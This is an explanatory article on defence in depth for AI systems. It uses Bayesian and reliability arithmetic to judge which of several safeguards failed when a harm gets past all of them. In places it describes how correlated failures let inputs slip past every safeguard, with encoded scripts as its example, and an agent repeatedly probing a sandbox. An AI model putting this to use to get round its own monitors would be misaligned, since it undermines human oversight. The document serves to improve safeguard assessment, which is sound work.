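# Inferring which safeguard failed when several protections of an AI system fail together

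## Layered safeguards and what it means for them to fail together

Companies that build and run AI systems protect them with several safeguards at once, and serious harm usually happens only when all of them fail to stop it. Someone then has to work out from the harm what each safeguard did, how far to trust it from now on, and what to fix. People who investigate accidents in power plants and hospitals have faced the same problem for decades, and much of the useful thinking about it comes from them.

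A safeguard, or layer, is a single protection, either software or a person, meant to stop a harmful outcome by itself. A demand is an occasion when a safeguard has something harmful to stop. A safeguard's miss rate is the probability that it fails to stop something harmful that reaches it. A joint failure occurs when no safeguard stops the harm.

### The usual safeguards

Safety training changes the model itself, so that it declines when someone asks for a nerve agent recipe. Classifiers are separate programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, and one of them might block the same request before it reaches the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a variant, the activation classifier, which reads the model's internal signals as the model writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway.

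AI agents, which take actions on a computer as well as answering questions, need other protections. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, where an agent that deletes a database deletes only a copy. A rule layer compares each proposed action with fixed patterns and blocks, for example, a command that would wipe a production server. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tests a rule layer with 174 rules. A monitor checks behaviour over a longer period, such as an agent's whole run or many conversations, for patterns that no single message would show. Some developers also add a human check by requiring the user to confirm an agent's plan before the agent acts, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

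### Why developers stack them

None of these safeguards is good enough alone. In late 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. Developers therefore combine safeguards, a strategy known as defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this strategy as a core principle of risk management.

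Layering safeguards is appealing because several weak ones can together be more reliable than one strong one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safety technique that fails 1 time in 100 with ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. Harm is assumed to require all ten to fail. If the ten are independent, meaning that one technique's failure does not change the probability that another fails, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they fail under exactly the same conditions, nine of the ten add no protection, and the stack fails 1 time in 10, which is more often than the single technique.

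The standard picture of defence in depth comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared defences to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human error* (2000), an article for doctors. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through when the holes in many slices momentarily line up. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from a US health agency, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices in that example include a convention for marking left and right on scans, a signature on the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and another check in the operating room.

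The holes in Reason's Swiss cheese model open, shut and move. Some come from active failures, which are slips and violations by people working directly with the system, like the operators at Chernobyl who switched off one safety system after another. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that staff have learnt not to trust. These result from decisions by designers and managers and can lie dormant for years. The model took about ten years to reach its familiar form, and *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) credits John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, with directly influencing it. AI companies have since borrowed the model. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* presents the company's robot safety framework as a stack of Swiss cheese slices.

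The holes might line up by chance or because of a common cause, and the picture doesn't show which. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024), a standard for investigating incidents at the department's facilities, warns that layers are not always independent and can support or weaken one another.

### Three safeguards in a row

Suppose an AI agent has three safeguards. A classifier reads each request and misses 1% of the harmful ones. A monitor checks the actions the agent then proposes and misses 5%. A human reviewer must approve everything the classifier and monitor let through, and misses 10%. The figures are invented, and each is a safeguard's miss rate when used alone on the same broad mix of harmful requests.

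If the three fail independently, the probability that all of them miss is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00005, or 1 demand in 20,000. Out of a million harmful demands, 10,000 get past the classifier, 500 of those get past the monitor, and 50 of those get past the reviewer.

Without independence that multiplication is wrong, but a more general one always holds. Write A for "the classifier misses", B for "the monitor misses" and C for "the reviewer misses". Then

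P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The middle term is the monitor's miss rate on the demands that the classifier missed. This is the only monitor miss rate that matters in service, because the monitor never receives what the classifier stopped. The 10,000 demands that the classifier missed are not a random sample of the million, and may well be the subtle or oddly worded ones. Suppose the monitor misses 40% of them and the reviewer misses half of what is left. 2,000 harmful demands then get through, or 1 in 500, which is forty times the independent figure, even though each safeguard's score on the full million can be unchanged. At worst, the monitor and the reviewer miss everything that the classifier misses, and the joint rate is 1 in 100. The joint rate can also fall below the independent figure of 1 in 20,000 if the later safeguards are especially good at catching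 what the classifier misses.

Yang found both patterns among 560 harmful agent actions, none of them written by an attacker adapting to the defences. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions, and an AI judge, a language model that reads the action and gives a verdict, missed 10.5%. They both missed the same 1.3% of actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent.

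*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) defines a second reviewer's contribution as the share of the first reviewer's misses that it catches, or 1 − P(both miss)/p, where p is the first reviewer's miss rate. Yang's judge caught about 90% of what the rule layer missed, much as its solo score would suggest. Behind another judge, the same calculation gives about 50%.

A safeguard tested alone may perform differently behind other safeguards. OpenAI's jailbreak evaluation of GPT-5.6, for instance, tested the model without the full set of production safeguards. OpenAI describes the result as a measure of one layer, and it does not give the model's miss rate on attacks that have already beaten a classifier. Multiplying the miss rates of safeguards tested alone is still a sensible place to start, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues, because it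 exposes attacks that meet only one control or none. The product can mislead, the book explains, because text that an input classifier cannot parse also gets past the output classifier. Miss rates measured in English therefore cannot be multiplied to get the combined miss rate for a system used in India.

Two checks should be counted as one safeguard if the second examines only what the first flags. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a first classifier that uses little compute flags suspicious exchanges and passes them to a second stage for a closer look. Harm gets through if *either* stage misses it, because the second stage never sees an exchange that the first does not flag. The same applies to a monitor and a human reviewer who looks only at what the monitor has flagged. The reviewer in the running example counts as a separate layer because they look at everything the monitor lets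 through.

### Three questions inside one

"Which safeguard failed?" sounds like one question. It runs together at least three:

- What did each safeguard do in this event?
- How reliable is each safeguard in general?
- Which safeguard should someone repair, and who should answer for the failure?

Suppose one harmful request gets past the classifier, the monitor and the reviewer. Logs can establish that all three missed it, but they provide little evidence of how reliable each safeguard is across many requests. The reviewer still has the highest miss rate in earlier tests, and how far a single event should change those figures is a separate calculation. Which safeguard to fix also depends on how much work each fix would take. The classifier may be the best one to fix, even though it has the lowest miss rate, if a week of retraining would teach it to catch such requests. And if the reviewer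 had 400 approvals to get through that hour, whoever set the workload may bear most of the responsibility.

The U.S. Department of Energy's procedures separate how barriers failed from who was culpable. Investigators use barrier analysis to determine how each barrier performed, why it failed and how it affected the incident. They use a separate method, a decision tree, to work out how much culpability lies with the individual or team and how much with the organisation. Reason wanted investigators to ask "not who blundered, but how and why the defences failed". He said they often ask who blundered because blaming a person is emotionally more satisfying than blaming an institution, and legally more convenient.

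*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the assumptions in an accident model shape the procedure of an analysis and, through it, the results. The domino model of the 1930s treated an accident as five falling dominoes, most of them concerned with the person involved, so an investigator who starts from it will tend to find a person at fault. An investigator who starts from the Swiss cheese model will look for a weakness in every safeguard.

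### Why a joint failure does not single out a culprit

In the simplest kind of joint failure, every safeguard was switched on, received the request and missed it. The usual test for which miss caused the harm looks for a but-for cause, something without which the outcome would not have happened. If the classifier had caught the request and everything else had stayed the same, the system would have blocked it and no harm would have followed. The same is true of the monitor and the reviewer, so all three misses are but-for causes.

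If each safeguard can stop the harm by itself, the harm happens only when all of them miss, so each miss is a but-for cause. This is true regardless of the safeguards' miss rates or order. The classifier's rare miss is as much a but-for cause as the reviewer's common one. A catch at the start would have prevented the harm just as surely as a catch by the reviewer, though the reviewer's miss is easier to picture because it came last.

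Looking for one faulty part can work when a mistake in any single part is enough to spoil the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an AI assistant that retrieves documents, writes an answer from them, and wrongly tells an insurance officer that a policy covers damage from a burst water heater. If the exclusion clause was missing from the retrieved text, retrieval failed; if the clause was there and the answer contradicted it, the writing failed. On 600 simulated wrong answers with a known cause, a rule of this kind identified that cause 91% of the time. It can do this because one stage can fail while the other is sound. When stacked safeguards fail together, however, a complete log shows that all of them failed.

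Deciding whether one safeguard's miss was worse than another's means comparing each safeguard's performance with what people could reasonably expect of it, which takes evidence from outside the event. For example, the request may have been so crude that any decent classifier should have caught it, while the reviewer had no way to tell. That difference may matter a great deal for repair.

### What state each safeguard was in

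In many incidents, some safeguards never had a chance to catch anything. An analyst therefore has to establish which of six states each safeguard was in before deciding which ones missed something.

| State | In the running example | Did the demand test the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent or switched off | An engineer had disabled the monitor for a trial | No |
| Present but never challenged | The agent used a route that needs no approval, so nothing reached the reviewer | No |
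| Challenged and missed | The classifier processed the request and passed it as harmless | Yes |
| Raised an alarm that nobody acted on | The monitor flagged the action and the alert sat in a queue | Detection worked; the response did not |
| Worked too late | The monitor halted the agent after it had sent the data | Yes, and it was too slow |
| Worked | The reviewer refused the action | Yes |

An example in the U.S. Department of Energy standard shows why these distinctions matter. A pipefitter using a jackhammer indoors struck a 13,200-volt cable. The engineering drawings in use were preliminary and did not show the cable, so that barrier was challenged and missed. The site had a permit process for indoor excavation, but the pipefitters and the planner did not know about it and nobody applied, so that barrier was never challenged. The pipefitter was not wearing suitable protective equipment,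 so that barrier was absent. Recording three misses would be a mistake because the accident gives no evidence that the permit process tends to overlook cables when people use it.

The but-for test is also weaker when a safeguard was absent. If a safeguard was on but missed the demand, we suppose that it caught it, which would have prevented the harm. If it was off, we suppose only that it was on, and it might have missed the demand anyway. If the monitor in the running example had been on, it would have caught 95% of typical harmful demands, but perhaps far fewer of those that had already got past the classifier.

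A safeguard can also be switched on and make no difference. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran several defences on the same 800 attack prompts. Two of them, a filter and a probe that reads the model's internal signals, blocked none of the prompts and returned the unprotected model's response every time. Each would be recorded as missing 800 times, although its presence changed nothing on those prompts.

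It is unclear whether to score an ignored alarm as a catch or a miss. One of the judges Yang tested returned "review", meaning that a human should decide, on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Switching between counting those verdicts as catches and counting them as misses reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right choice depends on whether a person responds to the referral, so an investigator has to check the person's response as well as the alarm.

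Some safeguards are designed to act after the model has responded. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists offline detection and threat disruption alongside trained refusals and classifiers. Offline detection can cut short a long campaign of misuse, but it cannot undo the first harmful answer, so whether it worked depends on which harm the investigator is considering.

Even the last state, "worked", can appear in an incident that ended badly. In one run, a sandbox might block forty of an agent's attempts to reach the internet and let the forty-first through. Each state therefore describes how a safeguard handled a single attempt, so the analyst needs a separate entry for each one.

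## What one joint failure says about each safeguard if they are independent

Once an analyst has established that a safeguard received a harmful demand and missed it, the analyst can add one failure to that safeguard's record. How much this failure should lower trust in the safeguard depends on its earlier results. The calculation is simplest if the safeguards are independent, though a joint failure can itself be a reason to doubt that they are.

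### Adding a miss to the record

If a safeguard has missed a out of n harmful demands, the obvious estimate of its miss rate is a/n. After one more miss the estimate becomes (a + 1)/(n + 1), and after one more catch it becomes a/(n + 1).

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Nobody knows the true miss rate p, so the analyst starts from a prior, here a curve giving the plausibility of every value of p between 0 and 1. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves whose height at p is proportional to

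p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − a − 1)

and whose average is a/n. If the miss rate is p, the probability of seeing a miss is simply p. Bayes' theorem therefore multiplies the curve by p, which raises the first exponent by one. The new curve, the posterior, is again a Beta distribution, with a + 1 misses in n + 1 trials.

The numbers a and n need not be whole or come from real trials. Suppose nobody has tested a reviewer, but the analyst guesses that the reviewer misses about 10% and puts little weight on the guess. The analyst can enter the guess as 0.5 misses in 5 trials.

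Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Beta distributions as one way to put error bars on language models' scores in small tests. The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which needs large samples. In simulated tests of 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, while the Beta intervals did well. The simulation drew its true scores from the same flat prior that the Beta method assumed, which favored it. Regardless of the simulation, though, the usual error bars shrink to zero width when a model gets every question right, so they would put the miss rate of a monitor with no misses in 20 trials at exactly zero. A flat prior, which adds one imaginary miss and one imaginary catch, gives 1 in 22, or 4.5%.

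### Three records after one failure

In the running example, suppose the logs show that the classifier, monitor and reviewer all received a harmful request and missed it. If their failures are independent, so that their miss rates multiply, and the analyst's priors are independent too, the analyst can apply Bayes' theorem to each safeguard separately, counting the joint failure only as one miss for each.

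| Safeguard | Record before | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 10 misses in 1,000 | 1.0% | 11/1,001 = 1.1% | 1.1 |
| Monitor | 1 miss in 20 | 5% | 2/21 = 9.5% | 1.9 |
| Reviewer | a guess worth 0.5 in 5 | 10% | 1.5/6 = 25% | 2.5 |

After one joint failure, the estimated probability that all three safeguards miss rises roughly fivefold, from 1 in 20,000 demands to about 1 in 3,800. Most of the increase comes from the two safeguards that nobody had tested much.

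The reviewer's estimate in the last row moved so far because the analyst had little evidence about the reviewer before the incident, so the size of the move doesn't establish that the reviewer is the problem. The analyst's prior put 95% of its weight on reviewer miss rates between 0.01% and 44%, which is close to having no idea. For the classifier, the same range ran from about 0.5% to 1.7%. If the analyst had treated the initial 10% guess about the reviewer as worth 5 misses in 50 cases, the same miss would have raised the estimate only to 12%. If the guess had been worth 0.1 misses in 1 case, the estimate would have risen to 55%.

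A sensible response is to test the reviewer. If they miss 9 of 94 further harmful requests, the estimate falls back to 10.5%.

If the logs had shown that the monitor was off, its estimate would have stayed at 5%.

### Sound or weak

Beta distributions suit an analyst who thinks a miss rate could lie anywhere in a range. Sometimes the analyst instead suspects that most safeguards of this kind work well but a few are badly broken. Suppose a sound safeguard misses 1% of harmful demands, a weak one misses 50%, and each safeguard has a 10% prior probability of being weak.

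After one joint failure, the probability that the classifier is weak is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.05/0.059 = 0.85.

The same holds for the monitor and the reviewer. A weak safeguard is fifty times as likely to miss as a sound one, so a single miss is strong evidence that a safeguard is weak.

A joint failure raises the probability that all three safeguards are weak from 1 in 1,000 to 61%. The probability that exactly one is weak, as someone looking for a single faulty safeguard would expect, falls from 24% to 6%. One weak safeguard isn't enough to make a joint failure likely, because the two sound ones would still both have to miss, which happens only once in 10,000 demands.

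Now suppose an audit finds that the reviewer is weak, approving everything within two seconds. The classifier and the monitor are each still weak with probability 0.85, as they would be if the audit had found the reviewer sound. The logs already show that the classifier missed the request, and nothing about the reviewer explains that miss.

This conclusion needs two kinds of independence, which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) distinguish in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*. The first is that the safeguards fail independently of one another. The second is that learning one safeguard's miss rate would not change the analyst's beliefs about another's. An analyst might accept the first but reject the second if, for instance, the same hurried team built all three safeguards, because finding that one was weak would then be a reason to suspect the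 others.

### Why finding one fault doesn't clear the others

People often reason differently about faults, and in many systems they are right to. If either of two broken parts is enough to spoil a result, finding one broken gives us less reason to suspect the other. The assistant that gave the wrong answer about the burst water heater is an example, since bad retrieval or bad writing could each have caused the error.

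Suppose two parts break independently, each with a prior probability of 0.1, and the analyst knows only that at least one broke. Both are intact with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so at least one is broken with probability 0.19. Given that at least one broke, each part is broken with probability 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.53. If an inspection finds the first part broken, the probability for the second drops back to 0.1. If it finds the first part intact, the second must be broken.

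The drop back to 0.1 is an example of explaining away. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an island where several types of mosquito carry the same disease. A patient with the disease has reason to suspect each type. If tests then show a bite from an infected mosquito of one type, the patient has less reason to suspect the others. Suspicion of the others falls all the way back to its level before the diagnosis only if such a bite always causes the disease.

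The pattern applies when either bite is enough on its own, but a joint failure requires the classifier, the monitor and the reviewer all to miss. An analyst who finds a careless reviewer and stops worrying about the classifier has therefore misapplied the pattern. In the two-type model, this mistake moves the classifier's probability of being weak from 0.85 back to 0.1, and its estimated miss rate from 43% back to 6%. The company then fixes the reviewer but keeps a classifier that is probably weak.

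A competent analyst may do this partly because adults expect one cause to be enough. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues showed people a machine that lit up when certain objects, called blickets, were placed on it. One group saw that no single object worked and that only a particular pair did. The group then watched a new set of objects, in which one failed alone but worked together with another. Given what they had already seen, the natural conclusion was that both were blickets. Children aged four and five judged the object that had failed alone to be a blicket about two-thirds of the time, while adults did so about a quarter of the time. Most adults kept looking for a single responsible object, even after seeing evidence that this machine needed two.

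Those adults were Berkeley undergraduates playing with a toy, and nobody has shown that incident analysts make the same mistake at the same rate. Cruz and colleagues note that people usually do less explaining away than the theory predicts, even when an "or" structure calls for it, so the mistake isn't simply too much explaining away. More likely, people misidentify the structure. Most everyday faults have one sufficient cause, and the question "which safeguard failed?" suits such faults.

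Explaining away can properly be used in a joint failure within a single safeguard whose state nobody recorded. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the monitor was off that day, and a 5% chance that it would miss the harm if it was on. Harm got past it, so the probability that it was off rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.69. "It was off" and "it missed" are competing explanations of the same fact, and a log showing whether the monitor was on would settle which is right. The monitor's miss and the classifier's miss are separate facts that each need an explanation, so one does not explain away the other.

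### What a file of accidents leaves out

The fivefold increase came from treating the joint failure as the only new evidence. The safeguards were probably stopping other harmful requests over the same period, and those successes should also count as evidence.

Suppose the system faced 20,000 harmful demands that year. The classifier missed 200 of them, the monitor missed 10 of those 200, and the reviewer missed 1 of those 10. Adding the whole year to the earlier records gives:

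- Classifier: (10 + 200)/(1,000 + 20,000) = 1%
- Monitor: (1 + 10)/(20 + 200) = 5%
- Reviewer: (0.5 + 1)/(5 + 10) = 10%

The estimates have not changed, because the earlier figures predicted one joint failure in 20,000 demands and one occurred. The reviewer's estimate jumped to 25% only because it left out nine catches.

A file of joint failures leaves out every harmful demand that at least one safeguard stopped. Every safeguard missed in every recorded case, so each one appears to have a miss rate of 100%. Fifty accidents could come from a million harmful demands and a stack that fails 1 time in 20,000, or from 5,000 demands and a stack that fails 1 time in 100. Without a count of the demands that the safeguards stopped, nobody can work out a miss rate from the file, however many accidents it contains.

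Public collections of AI incidents have this problem and others. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters between an incident and a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, make a record and report it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and counted as within scope. Each filter lets some kinds of incident through more often than others, and the biases multiply. A dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker is much more likely to reach the database than a harm that nobody noticed.

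*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents, including accidents, attacks and researchers' demonstrations. For 390 of them, the sources do not state how the protective controls performed. The researchers, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn that "controls that hold are seldom reported" and that their counts cannot show how well a control works.

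Most of the apparent benefit of human approval in their data comes from how the cases became public. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 54% of the 59 with fully autonomous agents and only 8% of the 25 where a person had to approve important steps. But 23 of those 25 are researchers' demonstrations or reports of vulnerabilities, which hardly ever involve real harm. The other two describe accidents or attacks in the wild, and harm occurred in both. In the fully autonomous group, 33 of the 59 records describe accidents or attacks in the wild.

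Self-driving cars are an exception, because companies must report incidents and the distance travelled provides a denominator for the incident rate. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used California's mandatory reports to check a public database. They tried to infer from each source which of six phases, modelled on epidemic surveillance, the problem was in. The two sources agreed barely more than they would by chance, scoring 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Distance travelled also measures only exposure, whereas calculating a safeguard's miss rate requires the number of harmful demands that reached it. One way for the companies running the systems to get that number is to log failures they catch before any harm occurs, as *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends.

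### Whole-system records and separate records

A company that counts every demand still has to choose between recording only whether the whole stack stopped each one and recording what every safeguard did. Littlewood and colleagues studied this choice for two software channels that protect an industrial plant. Both channels receive every demand, either can shut the plant down, and the system fails only if both fail. They call inference from whole-system results "black-box" and inference from each channel's results "clear-box". A whole-system record has two possible results for each demand, while a channel-by-channel record has four: both channels fail, only A fails, only B fails, or neither fails.

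The two records give the same information about a joint failure. The finer record adds information only about demands that the system stopped, because it shows when one channel failed and the other worked. An organisation that examines its safeguards individually only after an accident therefore collects this detail where it adds least.

How much separate records for each safeguard help depends on the prior. A common choice for four outcomes is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution by keeping a separate count for each outcome. The estimate for "both fail" is then that outcome's count divided by the total, however the other three outcomes divide up. Littlewood and colleagues show that with this prior, the separate records always give the same answer about the system as a record of the system alone, so choosing it for convenience loses whatever the separate records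 could have added.

They then tried a different prior, which assumes long experience has established that channel A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and channel B on 1 in 2,000. The only unknown is how often the two channels fail together, which could be anything from never to every time B fails. Before testing, the median estimate is 25 joint failures per 100,000 demands. The table gives the median after 10,000 test demands in which A failed 10 times and B failed 5 times.

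| Times both failed together | Estimate from the whole-system record, per 100,000 | Estimate from the separate records, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 15.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 28 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 44 |

The whole-system record makes the system look worse than the full evidence does if the channels never fail together, and better if all five of B's failures coincide with failures of A. The differences are modest, but they mean an analyst cannot assume that relying on the whole-system record is the cautious choice.

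The top row shows no joint failure in 10,000 demands, which is what we would expect if the channels were independent, since independent channels with these miss rates would fail together about once in two million demands. Littlewood and colleagues instead take the row as a sign that the channels tend to fail on different demands, because they say independent channels would have failed together 2.5 times. That figure reflects their prior, under which they expected about half of B's failures to be shared.

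Their example also contains a paradox. If neither channel fails in 10,000 demands, the median estimate of the joint failure rate rises from 25 to 42 per 100,000. This happens because the analyst fixed the two miss rates in advance. At those rates, 10,000 demands should produce about 15 failures, ten by A and five by B. These would affect 15 demands if they never coincided, but only ten if B's failures always coincided with A's. A run with no failures is more likely when fewer demands are affected, so it raises the calculated probability that failures coincide. The mistake is to treat the miss rates as certain. A perfect run should mainly suggest that the channels are better than the analyst thought, and the calculation can show this if the prior allows for uncertainty in the miss rates.

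How to interpret a near miss also depends on the prior. In the running example, the safeguards are assumed to fail independently, so a request that the monitor misses and the reviewer catches raises the estimates of both the monitor's miss rate and the chance that all the safeguards miss together. In Littlewood's example, the miss rates are fixed and the overlap is unknown, so a failure by one channel alone suggests that the channels fail at different times, which lowers the estimated chance of a joint failure.

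The overlap is harder to measure when AI safeguards run one after another than it was in the plant, because the log doesn't record whether the monitor would have caught the requests that the classifier blocked. To find out whether the monitor misses a larger share of the requests that get past the classifier than of the blocked ones, the company has to run the monitor on both.

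## When a joint failure points to a shared cause

A joint failure is often stronger evidence against independence than against any one safeguard. If the three safeguards in the running example are independent, they all miss the same demand only once in 20,000. If a shared cause makes them miss together, they may do so hundreds of times as often.

### Weighing a common cause

Suppose the analyst gives 5% credence to a hidden common cause that lets 2% of harmful demands past all three safeguards. Perhaps some requests carry their harmful instructions in an encoded script, which neither the classifier nor the monitor nor the reviewer decodes. The other 95% of the analyst's credence goes to independence. After one joint failure, Bayes' theorem puts the probability of the common cause at

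(0.05 × 0.02) / (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.00005) = 0.001/0.0010475 = 0.95.

The joint failure is 400 times as likely with the common cause as without it. In the earlier model, a weak safeguard was only 50 times as likely to miss as a sound one.

The classifier missed only 1% in testing, so a cause that lets 2% of demands past every safeguard must be something the tests left out. A test set without encoded scripts would explain the difference. The classifier may still miss only 1% of demands like those in the tests.

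If the common cause let the request through, the three misses are almost no evidence of how well each safeguard handles ordinary requests. If there is no common cause, the estimates rise as they did before. The last column of this table weights the first case by 95% and the second by 5%.

| Safeguard | Miss rate before | After, assuming independence | After, allowing for a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
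| Classifier | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Monitor | 5% | 9.5% | 5.2% |
| Reviewer | 10% | 25% | 10.7% |

The estimates for the individual safeguards hardly change, but the forecast for the whole stack gets much worse. The analyst should now expect a joint failure about once in 52 harmful demands. An analyst who never considered a common cause would expect one in 3,800 and would probably spend the repair budget on the reviewer.

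Explaining away applies here because a common cause and a separate weakness are competing explanations of the same miss. If the request was an encoded script, suspicion of all three safeguards falls. Learning that the reviewer approves everything instead raises suspicion of the other two. A joint failure without a common cause becomes less surprising, so the probability of a common cause drops from 95% to about 68%. The monitor's miss is then more likely to reflect a weakness of its own, and its estimated miss rate rises from 5.2% to about 6.5%.

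These figures leave out the demands that the safeguards stopped, which are evidence against a common cause. About 150 stopped demands, drawn from the same mix, would lower its probability from 95% to 50%, and about 300 would return it to 5%. If the system had faced 20,000 harmful demands that year, a common cause that let 2% through would have produced about 400 joint failures, so seeing only one would rule that cause out. The analyst would still have to consider causes that let a smaller share through, and recent ones such as a faulty update the week before. A single failure is also weaker evidence for a cause that lets fewer demands through. If the cause lets through only 1 in 1,000, the failure raises its probability from 5% to 51%.

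The initial 5% is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If the shared cause lets 2% of demands through and there is no count of stopped demands, an analyst would still favour independence after one joint failure only if they had started out more than 99.75% sure of it.

### When the calculated risk is tiny

It is hard to be that sure of any calculation, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue about estimates of catastrophic risk. A report that calculates a risk gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. A reader also has to allow for a flaw:

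P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report gives the risk of a disaster as 1 in a billion. A reader thinks the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possible flaw then adds a risk of 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the disaster did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than a billion-to-one accident.

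The same holds in the running example, where the common cause is the flaw. Before anything fails, the chance of a joint failure is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.00005, or about 1 in 955, and the common cause contributes 95% of it. After a joint failure, the probability that the common cause was present is also 95%, because by Bayes' theorem each explanation's probability after the failure equals its share of the predicted risk.

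The effect is larger when more techniques are combined. In the earlier example of ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10, even a 1 in 1,000 chance that they all fail under the same conditions raises the risk of all ten failing together from 1 in ten billion to about 1 in 10,000.

Ord and colleagues offer some evidence that flaws are common enough to matter. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of drug administrations, despite having good reason to be careful. These figures make a flaw rate of one in a billion hard to believe, though they don't measure errors in safety calculations.

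When a calculated risk is close to zero, a flaw is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for risks in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Correcting for possible flaws also matters little for moderate risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. An analyst therefore has much more reason to distrust the 1 in 20,000 for the stack than the 1% for the classifier.

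Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no estimate could ever be good enough. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument helps, because two such arguments are less likely to both be wrong than one is alone. Two safety analyses that multiply the same miss rates aren't independent arguments, since both would make the mistake of assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

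### Inputs that are hard for every safeguard

Safeguards can fail together without sharing a fault, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed this for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They illustrated it with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally common, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not 0.25, although neither coin affects the other.

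Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the probability that a safeguard misses x if we pick the safeguard at random from all those that developers might have built in the same way. Two safeguards built separately both miss x with probability θ(x)². Their joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)² over all harmful inputs, written E[θ²].

If m is the average difficulty, it is also each safeguard's overall miss rate. The variance of difficulty is the average squared distance from m:

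Var(θ) = E[(θ − m)²] = E[θ²] − 2m × E[θ] + m² = E[θ²] − m².

Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = E[θ²] = m² + Var(θ).

The first term, m², is how often both safeguards would miss if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. So whenever difficulty varies, two safeguards of the same kind will, on average, miss together more often than if they failed independently, even if each has a low miss rate.

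Suppose two safeguards each miss 0.1% of the easiest 99% of inputs and 90% of the hardest 1%, and their misses are independent within each group. Each safeguard then misses 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.00999, or about 1% of all inputs. Both miss 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.9² = 0.0081, or 0.81%. This is about 81 times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent across all inputs. The hardest 1% of inputs account for 99.99% of the joint failures. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind would lower the joint rate only to 0.73%, compared with about one in a million if all three were independent.

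After such a failure, the analyst learns more from examining the request than from ranking the safeguards. Each safeguard's 1% score was correct. Training one of them to miss only 10% of the hard inputs would cut joint failures by a factor of nine, while eliminating its misses on easy inputs would make almost no difference.

Difficulty seems to matter for AI safeguards too. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* attributes 71% of the association between the safeguards' misses to how hard each harmful behaviour is to elicit from the undefended model.

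Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, illustrates this reasoning with two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail as well. A pump that fails under one set of conditions is also more likely to fail under others, because it is probably a weak pump. Similarly, several safeguards missing the same request suggests that the request is hard to catch, while one safeguard missing several unrelated requests suggests that the safeguard is weak. A single joint failure is the first case, because it involves several safeguards and only one request.

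Adding more safeguards of the same kind can make up for this, but it takes many of them. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that decide an output by majority vote. In one invented population, programs fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. If the programs failed independently, five would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but it takes seventeen. If an input causes most programs to fail, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely on that input. The same would apply to a panel of AI judges that decides by majority vote.

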